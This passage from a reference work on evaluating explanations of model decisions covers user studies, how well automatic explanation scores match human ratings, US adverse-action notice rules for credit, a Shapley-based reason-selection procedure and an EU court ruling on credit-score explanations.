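|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Actionable explanations led to significantly better test scores than empty ones. For someone who solves a puzzle in the minimum two moves, the average scores correspond to about 30 seconds with actionable explanations and 48 seconds with empty ones. The advantage of actionable explanations over no explanation was not significant. During practice, people with empty explanations did significantly better than people with none, so practice scores alone would have made empty explanations look helpful.

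In the surveys, the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the agent or the perceived power of the explanations. If anything, people rated the actionable explanations as less powerful than the empty ones. With about 30 people per group, this is weak evidence that everyone felt the same. But a researcher relying on the surveys would have had no reason to choose the explanations that taught people more. Shymanski and colleagues had also expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than no explanations, but they didn't. The researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever one appeared.

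An explanation can also be uninformative because it was written for a different case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) asked people to judge how large a model's error was. Everyone saw the features, SHAP attributions and some performance figures. Some also saw a language model's explanation of the prediction, and others saw an explanation written for a different prediction.

| Written explanation | Correct judgements | Average confidence |
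|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this prediction | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For another prediction | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were no larger than chance would produce, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the matching passages may have improved accuracy somewhat. The matching passages significantly increased confidence, and the increase from the mismatched passages was very close to significant. Measuring only confidence would have made the matching passages look successful, and might have made the mismatched ones look successful too.

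### Automatic scores and human ratings

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many developers rely on scores a computer can calculate. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) checked such scores on a public ranking of systems that answer questions and pick sentences from Wikipedia as their explanation. Systems rank higher when their answers and sentences overlap more with those that people had marked as correct. Seventy-five online workers rated ten of these systems and five artificial ones on qualities such as how much the explanation helped them decide whether the answer was right.

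Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. The score that determined the ranking had a moderate correlation with the ratings for early systems but a low or negative one for later systems. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Only five people rated each system, so the exact figures are uncertain, but earlier studies of other tasks also found weak correlations. In one of them, the best of ten automatic scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with human ratings.

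These results show that a high automatic score is a poor predictor of how good people find an explanation. The results don't directly show whether a high score predicts better decisions, because Schuff and colleagues recorded only people's opinions and how long they took. They also describe a 2020 study by Buçinca and others in which people preferred and trusted one system but performed significantly better with another. A developer who replaced the automatic score with people's ratings could therefore still choose the less useful system.

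### Limits of the designs

Researchers who simulate an AI system can choose when it makes mistakes, which they need to do to measure whether people follow bad advice. But they often write or check the explanations too. Shymanski and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and Winikoff put his program's output into English himself. These experiments therefore show how people respond to good explanations, but not how often a real method would produce one or what people would do with a convincing but false attribution.

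The tasks are also short. Buçinca and colleagues tested learning right after 14 assisted decisions, so they don't know whether it lasts. A loan officer may use the same model for years, and could learn its weaknesses or stop reading the explanations. Most participants are online workers who lose little by being wrong and may know little about the subject. Professionals such as the ship's officers are more like the intended users, but it is hard to recruit enough of them to detect a modest effect.

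Researchers also have to decide whose answers to keep, and their rules can affect the result. Winikoff excluded 27 people because their answers to two sets of questions about trust didn't match, although trust was one of the outcomes he compared. Shymanski and colleagues kept only 208 of 371 test attempts, leaving out those that were unfinished, took too long or had too many mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues dropped people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI, which may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. All three had sensible reasons, since careless answers add noise. Repeating each analysis with everyone included would show how much the conclusions depend on these choices.

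## How the criteria are applied in research papers and in credit decisions

Researchers who invent explanation methods choose which criteria to test, but in the United States the law sets criteria for the reasons lenders give when they refuse credit.

### What researchers test

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve large computer science conferences for papers from 2014 to 2020 with words such as "explainable" or "interpretation" in the title. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 33% supported it only with a few examples that looked reasonable. Another 58% measured the quality of the explanations, and 22% of all the papers included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those studies, or about one paper in 20, recruited experts in the field where people would use the method.

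Most of the papers with measurements covered few criteria. Of these 181 papers, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties in the scheme that Nauta and colleagues devised, and 56 measured two. The review also lists which papers used each automatic test, including some papers that applied or evaluated existing methods. These are some of the tests, with the criteria named as elsewhere in this reference:

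| Criterion | Test | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | compare the explanation with one that experts would expect | 62 |
| Complexity | measure the explanation's size | 39 |
| Faithfulness | delete or add features in order of importance | 31 |
| Fidelity | compare the explanation's predictions with the model's | 24 |
| Stability | change the input slightly | 19 |
| Contrastiveness | check that explanations for different classes differ | 6 |
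| Consistency | explain two models that give the same outputs | 2 |

The most popular test in the table doesn't check whether an explanation is true of the model. The test of contrastiveness is also weak, because two heatmaps can differ without showing what made the model choose one class over the other. Abnormality isn't among the twelve properties. Measuring size shows whether an explanation is short, but not whether it cites the causes a person would want to know about.

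Practice improved somewhat during the period. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell, and the number of papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one rose from none in 2016 to 29 in 2020. But the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Some authors skipped measurement because they considered their models interpretable by design, although even a simple type of model can grow too large for anyone to follow.

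More recent evidence suggests that the two kinds of testing are still separate, at least for recommender systems. *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations* (Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein, 2025), which draws on a reading of 1,012 papers, reports that papers introducing new methods mostly evaluate the method and its raw output, while user studies evaluate the finished presentation, often with simulated explanations. Researchers rarely follow one method all the way from its calculations to its effect on users. The paper gives no percentages, so it can't be used to tell whether user studies have become more common since 2020.

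They also describe a common shortcut for evaluating written explanations, which is to score the text by its similarity to customer reviews. This is another measure of plausibility, and it is biased because people with very good or very bad experiences are the most likely to write reviews.

### The rules for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and also when they make certain unfavourable changes to existing accounts. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of it. The part on notices, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, contains versions of several criteria:

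| Rule | Criterion |
|---|---|
| The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" | faithfulness |
| The lender must give the actual reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant | faithfulness over plausibility |
| The lender must disclose the principal reasons, and more than four are unlikely to help | selectivity and sparsity |
| The lender may choose reasons by comparing the applicant with people who just passed, or with all applicants | contrastiveness |

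A lender whose scoring system uses the age of an applicant's car, for example, must name that factor if it was a principal reason for the decision. But the lender needn't explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had moved too recently.

The two permitted comparisons can give different main reasons for the same refusal. The second bank described earlier scores applicants with the sum 0.3 + 0.35A − 0.15B + 0.25C and approves those above 0.6. Suppose 10% of its applicants have a high income (A), 30% have a missed payment (B), and the bank refuses a man who has only a missed payment. Everyone it approves has a high income, so he scores 0.35 less for income than applicants who just passed, and at most 0.25 less on anything else. Under this comparison, income is the main reason for his refusal.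 The average applicant, however, gets only 0.035 for income and loses 0.045 for missed payments. Compared with all applicants, the man is 0.035 short on income and 0.105 short on missed payments, so the missed payment becomes the main reason.

Comparing the applicant with those who barely passed explains why the bank refused him rather than approving him. Comparing him with all applicants explains why he scored below average, which is less useful to him here because the bank would also refuse someone with an average score. The CFPB accepts either method, and any other that gives substantially similar results.

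In 2022, the CFPB stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to lenders that use complex algorithms. Shanklin and colleagues note that in 2025 the CFPB withdrew this guidance and a related document from 2023 as part of a wider withdrawal, but that the statute and the official interpretation remained in place.

A larger revision of Regulation B followed in April 2026 and took effect in July. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, one of the main changes was to remove the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be illegal because it harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend the harm. The revision kept the requirement to give reasons unchanged. It also kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, which is the kind of discrimination the notices are mainly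 meant to discourage.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

The comparisons that the CFPB describes assume that each factor has its own score. The first bank's model has no such scores, since a repayment counts only when there is a missed payment to repay. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for models of this kind. As Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe it, the lender starts with a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default. The procedure has four steps:

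1. Combine closely related features into factors, such as several measures of overdue debt.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors.
4. Report the factors with the largest contributions.

The score is the log-odds of default, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the estimated chance of default. Higher scores are therefore worse for the applicant.

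Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated credit card applicants, with a rule that refuses anyone whose chance of default exceeds 25%. One refused applicant had an 86% chance of default. When they treated every feature separately, three measures of overdue debt contributed 1.85, 1.71 and 0.98, and a short credit history contributed 1.57. A notice with two reasons would have listed overdue debt twice and left out credit history. After they combined related features, overdue debt contributed 4.48 and credit history 1.79, so a two-reason notice would include both. Combining features also avoids some of the strange inputs that arise when a method changes one feature without changing those related to it.

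Combining features can hide useful information, as the loan model shows. The first bank refuses the applicant's brother, who has a high income and a missed payment he hasn't repaid. The whole gap in his score comes from the missed payment if the bank compares him with someone who has a high income and no missed payment, and from the lack of repayment if it compares him with his sister. If the bank combines the two features into "payment record", it will give that as the reason whichever approved applicant it chooses for the comparison. But he won't learn from this reason that repaying would have got him the loan.

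*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) raises the same problem for a factor that combines several facts about credit cards and similar accounts. A large contribution from this factor doesn't show whether the applicant's balance is too high, her credit limit is too low, or she is using too much of that limit.

Nair and colleagues also argue that lenders should use models whose estimates move in the direction experts expect, so that, for example, more overdue accounts never lower the estimated risk. The first bank's model would fail this requirement, because a repaid missed payment raises its score. The bank could make the model's true explanations more plausible by changing the model. The CFPB's rules don't allow the bank to change only the explanation, because the explanation would then be false.

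Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure. The application shows commercial interest, but not that the bank uses the procedure for real decisions.

### The test implied by the procedure

Nair and colleagues proposed a way of choosing reasons, not a way of measuring whether the reasons are faithful. Shanklin and colleagues worked out a test that would rank possible notices exactly as the procedure does. It is a variant of faithfulness correlation, in which the tester replaces the applicant's values for a group of factors, D, with the reference's. For a notice N that names k factors, the score is

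corr(s(x) − s(x with D replaced), |N ∩ D| / k),

where s is the log-odds of default and |N ∩ D| is the number of factors that are both in the notice and in the group. A notice does well if the risk tends to fall further when the group contains more of the factors it names. The tester picks groups with one factor, or with all but one, more often than groups of middling size. With these weights, Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among notices of the same length, the best are those that name the factors with the largest Shapley contributions.

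Writing the procedure as a test shows that two choices need justification: which approved profile to use as the reference, and how to divide an effect among the factors that jointly produce it.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the standard for approval. A notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving her, and a close reference shows her where she fell short. One of the CFPB's two example methods uses applicants who just passed, but legal support for this view is limited because the CFPB also allows a comparison with all applicants. The procedure allows a close reference, but the Wells Fargo example used a much safer profile, with a 1.6% chance of default when the limit was 25%.

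Nair and colleagues point out two practical drawbacks of using the nearest approvable profile as the reference. The boundary between approval and refusal is itself an estimate, and a lender may struggle to explain to customers why each had a different reference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* instead averages over real applicants who narrowly passed, up to 50 for each refusal. It tries both choosing them at random and choosing those most similar to the refused applicant, and notes that the Shapley rule gives no reason to prefer either method.

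The second choice is harder to settle. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to her log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if she corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
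| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent applications, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If her file overstated her use of credit, the notice would give her no reason to check that figure.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is also an incomplete solution. When either of two problems is enough for a denial, as with the savings and the guarantor earlier, correcting only one has no effect, so neither gets any weight. The rules require the principal reasons but don't define how to divide a joint effect.

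According to Shanklin and colleagues, the law is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. The second purpose favours telling this applicant about her use of credit, though it doesn't completely settle what the notice should say. The legal texts show what lawmakers hoped notices would do, and the example uses simulated customers, so only studies of refused applicants could show whether such a notice leads more people to correct errors or get credit later.

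### The European ruling on credit scores

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse someone a contract costing €10 a month.

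The court ruled that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An agency that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to the relevant authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

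The ruling, like the US rules, requires explanations to be faithful and discourages overloading people with detail. But the court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Under the US rules, the first bank could probably refuse the applicant's brother and give "payment record" as the reason. The kind of explanation the European court suggested could tell him that, with a repayment on his file, he would have scored 0.9 instead of 0.3 and got the loan.
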